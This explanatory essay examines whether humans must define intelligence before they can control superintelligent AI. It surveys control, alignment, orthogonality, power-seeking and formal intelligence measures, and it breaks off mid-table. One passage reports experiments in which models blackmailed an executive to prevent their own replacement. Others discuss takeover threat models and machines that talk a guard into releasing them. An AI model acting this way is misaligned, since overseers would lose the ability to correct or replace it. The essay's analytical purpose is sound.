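# Does human control over superintelligent machines require a definition of intelligence first?

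## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do mental work, such as playing chess, translating a letter or writing a program. Some people in the field have wondered since its early years what would happen if a machine outdid humans at nearly all such work, and whether humans could still direct it. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks (2019) traces the idea at least as far back as Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computing. Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though he thought humanity would still feel humbled.

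Researchers do not yet agree on a definition of intelligence. Some writers conclude that they must agree on one before anyone can hope to control a machine more intelligent than its makers. Others think the lack of an agreed definition hardly matters. Much of the disagreement depends on what "control" and "definition" mean.

### Control, authority and alignment

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of proofs about what AI cannot do, gives a general definition of control in the engineer's sense. A system is any part of the universe, and a state is a condition of the universe. System A controls system B when A can influence B to reach one of the states A desires. A driver controls a car in this sense as long as the wheel and pedals take it where the driver wants to go. When A is a group of people and B is a machine, control is the people's ability to bring the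 machine's behaviour within the set of outcomes they choose, including the ability to stop or correct it.

Brcic and Yampolskiy define intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its environment when it lacks sufficient knowledge and resources, but their definition of control does not refer to intelligence. Control is also different from safety because, as Brcic and Yampolskiy note, people make unsafe choices, and a machine under perfect control will carry them out.

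Control can also be more or less direct. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey lists four kinds. Suppose an owner tells the machine that runs the house to cut the heating bill. Under explicit control, the machine takes the words literally and switches the boiler off in January. Under implicit control, it applies some common sense and leaves enough heat on to keep the pipes from freezing. Under aligned control, it infers that the owner wanted a smaller bill in a house that is still comfortable. Under delegated control, it decides what would be best for the owner in the long run and does that, whatever happens to the bill. An owner who has delegated this much chooses very little, so "control" may no longer be the right word.

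Authority, unlike control, is the recognised right to decide what a machine may do. When a thief drives off in a stolen car, the owner still has authority over the car but has lost control of it. The worry with AI is mostly that people will end up in the owner's position. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wants the industry to guard against both accidental and intentional transfers of control to AI. After an accidental transfer, laws and job titles might stay the same even though nobody could make the machine comply. In an intentional transfer, people could give up their authority as well.

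Alignment, in its usual sense, means that a machine wants what people want, or at least acts as though it did. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, separates it from the narrow "control problem", which is how humans can remain in control of an AI system once it is superintelligent. The wider problem, which some call value alignment, is how to make sure that the system turns out well by human lights. A prisoner is under control and may share none of the warden's aims. A good guardian shares a small child's interests, and the child does not control the guardian. OpenAI relies on the same distinction: according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company holds that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. (Brcic and Yampolskiy use "alignment" in a sense of their own, for a group in which every member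 does at least as well by working together as by acting selfishly.)

### Superintelligence

Discussions of machines beyond human intellect usually start with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1966, though most later writers date it to 1965). The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In a passage that Müller reprints, Good defined it as a machine that could far outdo "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

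Good attached the condition, which some later quotations omit, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". So the first well-known statement of the idea already includes the control problem. Good's surprising answer was to expect the machine to provide the instructions for controlling it, and he did not ask people to work out first what intelligence is.

Most current writers prefer the word "superintelligence" and take its meaning from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), "tentatively" applies the term to an intellect of any kind that far outstrips "the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that matters. Bostrom leaves open how such an intellect works and whether it has conscious experience. His earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), was an intellect "much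 smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among which he counted social skills and wisdom as well as creative work in science. He excluded companies and the scientific community, partly because they do many things worse than a single brain (nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community") and partly because they "are not intellects".

That exclusion depends on the word "intellect", which determines whether a company counts, but the passage gives no test for what an intellect is. Good's version has the same weakness, since someone who does not know what intelligence is will hardly know which activities are intellectual. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) restates it in logical form: a machine is superintelligent if and only if, in every intellectual domain, its intelligence far surpasses that of every human. This wording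 is tidier but still leaves "intelligence" unexplained. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter complain that a definition based on abstract thinking merely moves the difficulty to the phrase "abstract thinking". The same could be said of "intellectual" in Good's definition and "cognitive" in Bostrom's.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) also criticizes Bostrom's definition, calling it "provocative but fuzzy". Müller objects that Bostrom seems to treat intelligence as a single dimension on which one could rank every possible agent, without discussing intelligence at any length. The philosopher David Chalmers acknowledges in *The Singularity* (2010) that Good's argument depends on there being such a thing as intelligence and on its being comparable between systems. He describes a superintelligence as a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent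 human as that human is beyond a mouse, which conveys the scale but gives no units for measuring it.

A definition can be useful even if it relies on an everyday notion. People could tell that one room was warmer than another long before they could explain warmth.

### Four things that go by the name of "definition"

Temperature is a useful comparison, because with temperature it is easy to see that "defining" a thing can mean at least four separate jobs.

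Physicists explain what temperature is by defining it as, roughly, how energetically the particles of a body move at random. This definition applies to both a cup of tea and a star. A general definition of intelligence would similarly explain what intelligence is in any system, human or machine. The best-known attempt, by Legg and Hutter, roughly equates intelligence with success across a wide range of environments.

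A measure, unlike a definition, is a procedure that assigns a number to a thing, whether or not anyone agrees what the number stands for. A thermometer is a measure, and instrument makers sold good mercury ones in the eighteenth century, when many chemists thought heat was an invisible fluid. That mistake did not make the readings less accurate. An exam is also a measure, and so is the score of a language model (a program that learns to predict text) on a set of test questions. The same work can offer both a definition and a measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recounts that Legg and Hutter began with a verbal definition and then built a mathematical one that yields a single number.

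A threshold is a value on some scale at which a duty or a prohibition begins. A school that sends children home when their temperature reaches 38 °C has set a threshold, and could lower it to 37.5 °C without changing what temperature is or how it is measured. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed that an international authority inspect AI systems and require audits above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power.

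Finally, people can stipulate what a word means for one document. A tenancy agreement may state that "adequately heated" means 18 °C in the living room from October to April. The phrase does not mean this in general, and the parties do not need it to. A well-known example in AI is "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a loose name for a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which OpenAI achieves AGI only when it has systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A contract may need only a test that both parties accept, even if that test would be absurd as a theory of the mind.

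In practice, some of these four can be present without the others. An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as it warms and breaks a circuit. It controls the temperature of a room with a measure of sorts and a threshold, and the people who live there don't need a theory of heat.

The comparison with temperature also shows the limits of a measure that has no general definition behind it. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so a mercury thermometer cannot measure anything colder, and to extend the scale physicists had to ask what temperature was, independent of how mercury behaves. Ratios on such a scale can also mislead. The number 20 is twice 10, but a day at 20 °C is less than 4 per cent hotter than a day at 10 °C on the absolute scale, which starts from the lowest possible temperature. Chalmers raises the same difficulty for intelligence. He notes that if Good's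 argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Anyone who wants to say how much smarter than people a machine is, or may become, has to choose a scale. Existing human tests do not settle the choice. Legg and Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, call them clearly inappropriate for a monkey or a new learning algorithm.

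### What "requires a definition" might mean

The claim that control requires a prior definition of intelligence has at least three readings, and an argument for one may not support the others.

Under the specification reading, people cannot state what they want to control until they know what intelligence is. An engineer needs an exact statement of what the controlled system must and must not do, and on this view no one can write it for a superintelligent machine without a definition of intelligence. Whether this is true depends on what the statement has to mention. "The machine never becomes more intelligent than its operator" mentions a mental quality, but "The machine stops within one second when the operator presses the button" does not.

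On the recognition reading, people might be able to write the specification but probably would not know when to apply it. They would have to tell when a machine has become capable enough to need safeguards, and then whether the safeguards are strong enough for that machine. Legg and Hutter observe that most people think they recognise intelligence when they see it, yet are unsure how to define or measure it. That confidence is a poor basis for judging a machine whose abilities exceed the judge's own, or one that is far ahead of people in some fields and behind them in others, though it may be enough for comparing two chess players.

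Under the agreement reading, companies or governments that mean different things by "superintelligence" either cannot adopt a common rule about it or adopt one and later find that they agreed to different things. The same problem can arise inside a single company. In 2023 OpenAI described superintelligence as systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI", which depends on what AGI means. The company's stated mission, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* also quotes, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its reported contract with Microsoft defines AGI by profit, so a machine could meet one definition but not the other.

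On any of the three readings, "requires" means that a definition is necessary for control, so that there can be no control without it. A definition would be sufficient if having it guaranteed control, and helpful if it made control likelier or easier. The physics of heat helped engineers improve their engines, but a thermostat works for people who have never studied physics, and knowing what temperature is does not by itself put out a fire. A single clear case of control without a definition would refute the claim that a definition is necessary, but not the claim that it is helpful. Nobody has built a machine that plainly meets Bostrom's description, so the available cases concern weaker machines, mathematical models, and rules that people have written in advance.

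Writers sometimes mix the claim that a definition is necessary with the weaker claim that it would help. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, reviewing Bostrom's book in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, argues that people can tackle its questions effectively "only once" they have a scientific account of biological intelligence. His next sentence makes the weaker claim, saying that they will then be "in a better position" to set up control structures. A definition might also be necessary in the end without having to come first, since people can refine a concept and the instruments for measuring it together, as they did with temperature.

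There are three main positions on the claim. Koch's is that people must understand intelligence before they can control the machines effectively. The second is that the lack of a definition is not an obstacle, because the argument can proceed from particular abilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses "intelligence" as a label for a "loose cluster" of abilities and adds that very little will depend on the term. The third is that people can specify control directly, by stating what they must be able to make the machine do or stop doing, without mentioning its intelligence.

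## The argument that a definition must come first, and the replies

Koch gives his view in two sentences, and other writers who say a definition or theory of intelligence must come first are nearly as brief about why control should depend on it. Which steps they leave out depends on whether their argument is read as being about specification, recognition or agreement.

All three versions start from researchers' disagreement about what intelligence is. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) sets out some rival definitions. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to generalise and acquire new skills. Pei Wang defines it as adaptation with limited resources, while Legg and Hutter measure it by success at reaching goals in many environments. The choice of definition can change which of two machines counts as more intelligent. Suppose one program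 plays excellent bridge after a billion practice hands and another plays decently after twenty. The first reaches its goal more often, but the second ranks higher under Chollet's definition because it learns faster.

### Stating what the machine must do

On the specification reading, the argument runs as follows.

1. To control a machine, people need an exact statement of what it must and must not do.
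2. Nobody can write that statement for a superintelligent machine without knowing what intelligence is.
3. Nobody yet knows what intelligence is.

Conclusion: nobody can control a superintelligent machine until someone finds out.

Control does not usually require an exact statement. A shepherd directs a dog with a few whistles and corrects it when it goes wrong, so vague instructions are enough as long as the dog keeps responding. This method would fail with a machine that could prevent people from correcting it, and the machine's makers would have to get far more right in advance. So the premise is weak for most machines but much stronger for a superintelligent one.

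The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell defends something close to the second premise in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022). She begins with machines that did literally what they were asked to do. A programmer wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture, so he connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper. The robot started driving backwards. Mitchell concludes that without a better understanding of what intelligence is, and how separable it is from the rest of our lives, "we cannot even define the problem, much less find a solution".

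The vacuum cleaner example alone does not show that a definition of intelligence must come first. The programmer failed because his specification counted only collisions at the front. He could have fixed this by defining "collision" better and adding a sensor at the back. A cleverer machine would find more such gaps, making the specification harder to write, but the specification would still be about furniture and bumpers rather than intelligence.

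Mitchell's argument is stronger when she asks how a machine comes to have goals. In her account, the alarm about superintelligence follows from defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and from believing that people could insert any goal into a superintelligent machine and that the machine would then do anything to reach it. She finds no support in current psychology or neuroscience for the idea of a pure intelligence that has no goals until someone supplies them. Human intelligence is tied to values, a sense of self and a particular society, and she thinks a generally intelligent machine's goals would probably have to develop through an upbringing of its own. If she is right, engineers who try to write down the correct goal have misunderstood the task, which is more like raising a child.

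This is a good reason to want a theory of intelligence, and "theory" is the word Mitchell uses. An engineer could not learn from a one-sentence definition, even one that every researcher accepted, whether goals can be inserted. Mitchell also wants the theory to help solve alignment, which is a different problem from control, because a machine whose values had developed unexpectedly might still have a working off switch. Her argument applies to control only if no off switch is reliable on a machine whose goals conflict with being switched off.

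Some of the evidence has changed since 2022, when Mitchell judged that efforts to teach machines moral principles had done little to help them reason about real situations. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asking whether it would give tumours to every living human to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. Thorstad infers that advanced machines need not take instructions as literally as older ones did.

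However, what a model says in conversation is weak evidence of what it would do. Brock recounts a less comforting test in "The Gorilla Is Not an Argument", a September 2026 essay in Notes from the Circus. In experiments that the AI company Anthropic published in June 2025, models in fictional companies sometimes used their knowledge of an executive's affair to try to prevent their own replacement. The researchers had not explicitly told them to blackmail anyone, but had deliberately left the models to choose between failure and harm. People can describe and look for the behaviour in both tests without a definition of intelligence.

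### Whether the alarm uses one word in two senses

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a more precise charge than Mitchell's. They reduce the usual case for alarm to two premises and a conclusion:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. How intelligent a machine is places no limit on what goals it can have.

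Conclusion: superintelligent AI might wipe out the human species, a danger that writers in the field call an existential risk.

The second premise is Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which allows for an immensely intelligent machine that cares only about counting grains of sand. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion does not follow. They say this is more than a complaint that the terms lack definitions. The first premise concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater in every respect. The second concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal.

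They then try to repair the argument by giving "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises. If that meaning is general intelligence, the second premise looks false. Humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised ones, so a machine that far exceeds humans in virtually every domain should be able to do the same. If the meaning is instrumental intelligence, the first premise looks doubtful. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is already far better than humans at finding the means to its goal, but it poses no such threat because it has no information about anything beyond the board.

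To become dangerous, a game-playing machine would have to work out that money, electricity and its opponent's state of mind also affect whether it wins. Müller and Cannon call this moving to a wider frame. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. If a machine can widen its frame far enough to think of robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, they ask, why would it not also consider whether some things matter more than winning at Go?

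In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) answers that the case for alarm needs only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, but expects it to change them rarely, because it would judge any new goal by the one it already has. A machine built to make paper clips might consider preserving ecosystems instead, but it would choose whichever goal led to more paper clips, and so would normally carry on as before. Häggström imagines an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paper clip unless the first machine adopts the new goal, and offers it 10<sup>17</sup> paper clips if it does. The first machine then adopts the new goal because doing so leads to more paper clips.

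He treats moral thoughts the same way. The Go machine can consider whether killing all humans is bad, other things being equal. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", the answer is no. If it means something else, such as "increases suffering", the machine may well agree that the killing would be bad but have no reason to care.

Häggström acknowledges that this reasoning could fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it held, the paper-clip machine would give up its goal, and he admits that his argument is somewhat circular because it assumes that such goals can be stable. He doubts the Tall Order but does not claim to refute it. Since nobody can be certain either way, he argues, the possibility that it is true lowers the probability of catastrophe,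 but not to zero. Even if it were true, human survival would not be guaranteed, because the objectively true morality might not favour keeping humans alive.

Both sides can state the two meanings of "intelligence" clearly, but they still disagree about whether reasoning alone can change what an agent wants, a question on which Kant and Hume gave opposite answers. A general definition of intelligence could settle it only by assuming one of the answers. Even if Müller and Cannon are right, control is still needed, because they accept that a purely instrumental machine could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. Their criticism does undermine the common inference from "more intelligent than humans" to "out of human control". The inference fails for at least one kind of ability, since AlphaGo plays Go better than humans and remains under their control. Anyone who relies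 on it therefore has to say which abilities would put a machine beyond control.

### Knowing when a machine has become dangerous

The recognition reading gives a different argument.

1. To control a machine, people must be able to tell when it has become capable enough to need safeguards, and whether those safeguards are strong enough for it.
2. To tell this, they must measure its intelligence.
3. They cannot measure intelligence without first defining it.

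Conclusion: people cannot control a machine that may become superintelligent until they have defined intelligence.

The first premise is hard to reject. Someone could try to avoid it by putting the strongest possible safeguards on every machine from the start, but they would still have to know whether those safeguards were strong enough.

José Hernández-Orallo, who studies the measurement of intelligence in humans, animals and machines, supports the second premise. In a 2017 article on Cambridge Blog, he wrote that talk about the perils of superintelligence cannot go very far without an effective way to measure intelligence. But he does not ask for a definition first. He regards intelligence as a conglomerate of behavioural features and sees no gold standard for it in the animal kingdom. This view counts against the third premise, because evaluators who accept the view would look for ways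 to measure many separate abilities and traits, without needing to agree on a single quantity behind them.

Hernández-Orallo also thinks that too little intelligence can be dangerous. An autonomous machine needs intelligence to foresee the consequences of its actions and understand what the law allows, so he suggests that people should worry about "supersilly" robots in the short term. An alarm triggered only by very high intelligence would miss these robots.

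Brock comes closer to the third premise. He criticizes a comparison that goes back to a 2015 radio interview with Bostrom: the fate of gorillas depends on what humans do, and the fate of humans might come to depend on more intelligent machines in the same way. Brock objects that the comparison illustrates helplessness but does not identify which capacities produce it, or explain how a machine's capacities would give it power over people who resist. He argues that anyone who claims a test measures intelligence should provide a written account of what intelligence is and a reason to think the test captures it. He grants, though, that people can evaluate software without solving the philosophy of mind, and that his doubts do not make software safe. He asks only to see the tests when the claim is that a system reliably completes a certain class of tasks.

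If that is so, people may be able to choose safeguards without measuring intelligence. A zookeeper who builds an enclosure for a gorilla has to know how high it climbs, how hard it pulls and whether it can work a latch. She can learn this without a theory of gorilla intelligence, and she could not work out how high to build the wall from a score on a general test. The right safeguards for a machine similarly depend on how it could get past them, for example whether it can find flaws in the software that confines it or talk a guard into letting it out.

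But the zookeeper can also draw on long experience with gorillas, while the developers of a new kind of machine have no such experience. A good theory of intelligence might help them predict any abilities that nobody thought to test. The everyday notion of intelligence also gives some help, if Scott Alexander is right in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He argues that intelligence only has to exist in the fuzzy way that other concepts do, as a bundle of abilities that tend to go together. People can say that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, on any reasonable test, without appealing to an essence of strength. Verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, have a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between the grip strengths of a person's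 two hands is 0.76. If abilities go together in machines roughly as they do in humans, then a machine's excellence in one field gives people some reason to expect strength in others. As evidence that they do, Alexander points out that GPT-4 beat its predecessors on both parts of the SAT.

Alexander accepts that a fuzzy concept can rank only the clear cases. The concept of strength, for example, provides no objective answer to whether Tyson is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger. A machine that is ahead of people in some fields and behind in others is also a close case, and its overseers may have to decide at that stage whether their safeguards are still enough.

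### Agreeing on a common rule

On the agreement reading, the argument concerns the people who make the rules.

1. Control of superintelligent machines requires companies or governments to follow a common rule, because one careless builder could be enough to cause a disaster.
2. A common rule about superintelligence works only if the parties mean the same thing by the word.
3. They cannot mean the same thing by it until they agree what intelligence is.

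Conclusion: control has to wait for an agreed definition of intelligence.

Hernández-Orallo comes closest to this version when he calls measurement crucial for governance as well as for science, but again he asks for a measure rather than a definition. The third premise is the weakest, since parties can stipulate what a word means in a single document. Brock discusses OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by performance at economically valuable work. He grants that this might be a useful target for a company that sells automation, but objects that nobody has shown it to be an adequate account of intelligence. A common rule may not need such an account, since two governments could adopt the same test of economic performance while holding opposite theories of the mind.

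The harder task is to stipulate a definition that covers the machines the parties fear. A rule about valuable work could miss a machine that earns nothing but is very good at sabotage. To close that gap, the parties would have to agree on which dangers they want to prevent, which they could do without agreeing on what intelligence is.

### The forest fire

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the demand for a precise definition is irrelevant. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, on the book's website, they observe that a person caught in a forest fire burns whether or not they understand the chemistry. People also made fire before they understood combustion, and they may likewise build intelligent machines before they can define intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares use the word as a label for something people can observe but do not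 yet understand well. For example, something about human brains explains why humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the past thirty years and chimpanzees have won none.

This is right as a point about danger. Machines that made the Earth uninhabitable would harm people whether or not anyone had settled what intelligence is. The comparison does not show that such machines are coming, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue for that separately in later chapters. It also does not show whether people could control them, since a fire can burn someone who does not know how to put it out.

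People controlled fire long before they had a theory of it. For thousands of years they kept hearths, cut firebreaks and threw water on flames, and chemists explained combustion only in the eighteenth century. People knew from experience how fire spreads and what stops it, but their rules of thumb had limits. Water thrown on burning oil spreads the flames, and a person who understands why water puts out a wood fire is less likely to make that mistake. People also learned from fires that got out of hand, because those fires eventually burned out and left survivors who could try something else. Yudkowsky and Soares expect no survivors from a superintelligence that gets out of hand. A fire also doesn't look for a way round a firebreak. Success with fire therefore gives little reason to expect the same with a machine that can plan against its overseers.

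The working account of intelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares give in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* helps explain why they do not claim that control would be easy. They compare an intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but people call both engines because of the work they do. On this account, the work of intelligence is predicting what will happen and steering events to a particular outcome.

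Trainers can score prediction objectively if they choose the right rule. Suppose a machine assigns an 80 per cent probability to the sky being blue and 20 per cent to it being grey. One simple rule rewards the machine with the probability it reported for the true answer. Reporting its actual probabilities earns an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (The website gives 0.64, leaving out the second term.) Reporting 100 per cent for blue earns an average of 0.8, so this rule encourages overconfidence.

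Scoring by the logarithm of the probability fixes this. The honest report now averages 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50, while a report of 90 per cent for blue averages about −0.54. A claim of certainty averages minus infinity, because it scores minus infinity whenever the sky is grey. Honest reports therefore do best. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that as machines improve under this rule, their predictions tend to converge, since there is only one world to predict.

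Steering has no equivalent rule, because a score depends on the intended outcome. If Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple while Bob has the opposite tastes, a pineapple pizza means that Alice has steered badly and Bob has steered well. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Under this theorem, roughly, any agent that pursues outcomes without waste behaves as though it had beliefs, which others can check for accuracy, and a utility function, which can assign any values to outcomes. More training makes a machine's predictions more accurate but does not automatically make it pursue what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no simple score that is safe from gaming and measures how far a machine is trying to do what people want.

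If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, even a perfect measure of intelligence would not be enough for control, because it would leave out the machine's goals. But their account already takes a side in the dispute about goals. It treats a machine's goals as independent of its intelligence, which Mitchell doubts and Müller and Cannon deny for general intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that a machine might kill people without settling what intelligence is, but they rely on a particular account of it when they argue that a more capable machine will not automatically come to share human aims.

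### Power instead of intelligence

In *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) thinks that definitions of intelligence based on goals describe power instead. He recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. A narrower definition, such as skill with abstract concepts, avoids this result, but the people who are best at this do not run the world.

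Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust needed to get many people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, and thinks this is more likely than a single machine outwitting humanity. On this view, anyone who wants to keep control should consider both what people and institutions hand over to machines and how clever the machines are.

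Yudkowsky had answered a similar objection years earlier in MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, where he mocks people who say that success takes more than intelligence, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain". One reader of Patel's essay asked whether a person with an IQ of 70 could become president, since intelligence may be a strong ingredient of power without being the only one. The same reader added that humans on the savannah are weak alone but strong in large groups, and that an AI which can copy itself is already a group. These replies make Patel's forecast less secure, but being able to do something is still different from having other people's cooperation in doing it.

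The alarm does not have to mention intelligence at all. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, which Thorstad reproduces, has six premises. By 2070:

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build relevantly powerful and agentic AI systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
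4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

No premise refers to intelligence except in the name "AI". Thorstad's main criticism does not depend on a definition of intelligence either. He accepts that power is useful for many goals, but denies that this shows a machine would seek enough of it to disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he does not rob banks, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

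But "power" needs a definition too. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes it as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, which is almost word for word how Patel first defined intelligence. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) similarly counts as power the capability to bring about any conditions a person might desire, so that nobody has to list the goals that matter. An older measure, "empowerment", is how much a person's choice of action affects what happens next. A person with two buttons has one bit of empowerment if the buttons reliably produce different results, and none if they do the same thing.

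*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines power differently, for a person who receives messages from a machine. The person's power concerns what he or she can still secure, while the machine's concerns how far it can move the world from the course the person would otherwise have taken, so the capacity to destroy counts as well. The measure must track the ability to change outcomes, not the luck of having good ones within reach. Unlike the 2025 definition, it must not average over all the goals a person might have had, since this person has particular ones. If a country closes its borders, a citizen who never wanted to leave has lost nothing by the advice-channel measure, but has lost power by the 2025 definition because he or she can attain a smaller range of possible goals.

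The same definition captures what Patel says about cooperation. The machine's power must be zero when its messages have no effect, and equal to that of an agent acting directly when the person always complies. The same machine, with the same intelligence, could therefore have no power over one person and a great deal over another. The definition also requires a single number for the gap between what the person could attain at the start and what he or she actually attains. That number is much closer to a measure of control than a score for the machine's intelligence would be, because control is people's ability to bring about the outcomes they choose.

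## Formal definitions of intelligence and what they would give a controller

At least one definition of intelligence is exact enough to show what people trying to control a machine would gain if everyone accepted it. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* defines intelligence verbally, roughly as success at reaching goals across many environments, and then turns that definition into a formula. Researchers have since used the same mathematical framework to prove results about agents more capable than any computer could be, including one about interrupting them.

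### The formula and the ideal agent

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Their first example is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is either nothing or a dollar. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins were biased, an intelligent player would eventually notice and change the guess.

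The universal intelligence of an agent is its expected reward in every such environment, weighted and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
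- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular universal computer, called the reference machine.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it.
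- Σ means that the terms for all the environments are added together, and Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits those numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, which is about decisions with missing data, endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter describe a case in which the simple hypothesis is fatal. A stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and hands one over each time the player says "yes", but will shoot the player for saying "yes" in the thirteenth round.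 By then an intelligent player has learned to say "yes" and dies, while a less intelligent one who has missed the pattern may say "no" and live. Legg and Hutter reply that intelligence means choosing what is most likely to succeed given what one knows.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores very low on this definition because it can only play chess. It scores lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked after which observations.

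AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with the weights in the formula as its initial probabilities, and updates these probabilities after each observation. It then considers every possible future and picks the action with the greatest expected total reward. No program can work out K for every environment, so no computer can run AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score. *Universal Intelligence* suggests estimating the score from a random sample of environments. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a practical test, a task they describe as "not straightforward".

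The formula does not depend on what the rewards are for. An agent with a high score is good at getting rewards, whether for curing a disease or for spreading one. In Müller and Cannon's terms, Legg and Hutter have defined instrumental intelligence exactly.

### Changing the reference machine

A single score for every possible machine would let regulators set a threshold. However, the score depends on the choice of reference machine, and a different choice can reverse the ranking of two agents.

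Suppose an environment called Repeat rewards an agent for repeating its last action, and one called Switch rewards it for doing something else. Agent A usually repeats its last action, so its expected total reward is 0.9 in Repeat and 0.2 in Switch. Agent B changes its action more often, so its expected total reward is 0.3 in Repeat and 0.8 in Switch. The agents do equally well in every other environment, so only Repeat and Switch affect which one ranks higher.

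The first reference machine has a built-in command for repetition. It can describe Repeat in 2 bits but needs 4 bits for Switch, so the weights are 1/4 and 1/16. The second machine has a built-in command for alternation, and its program lengths are the other way round. (Real programs would be much longer, but the arithmetic works the same way.)

| | Agent A | Agent B |
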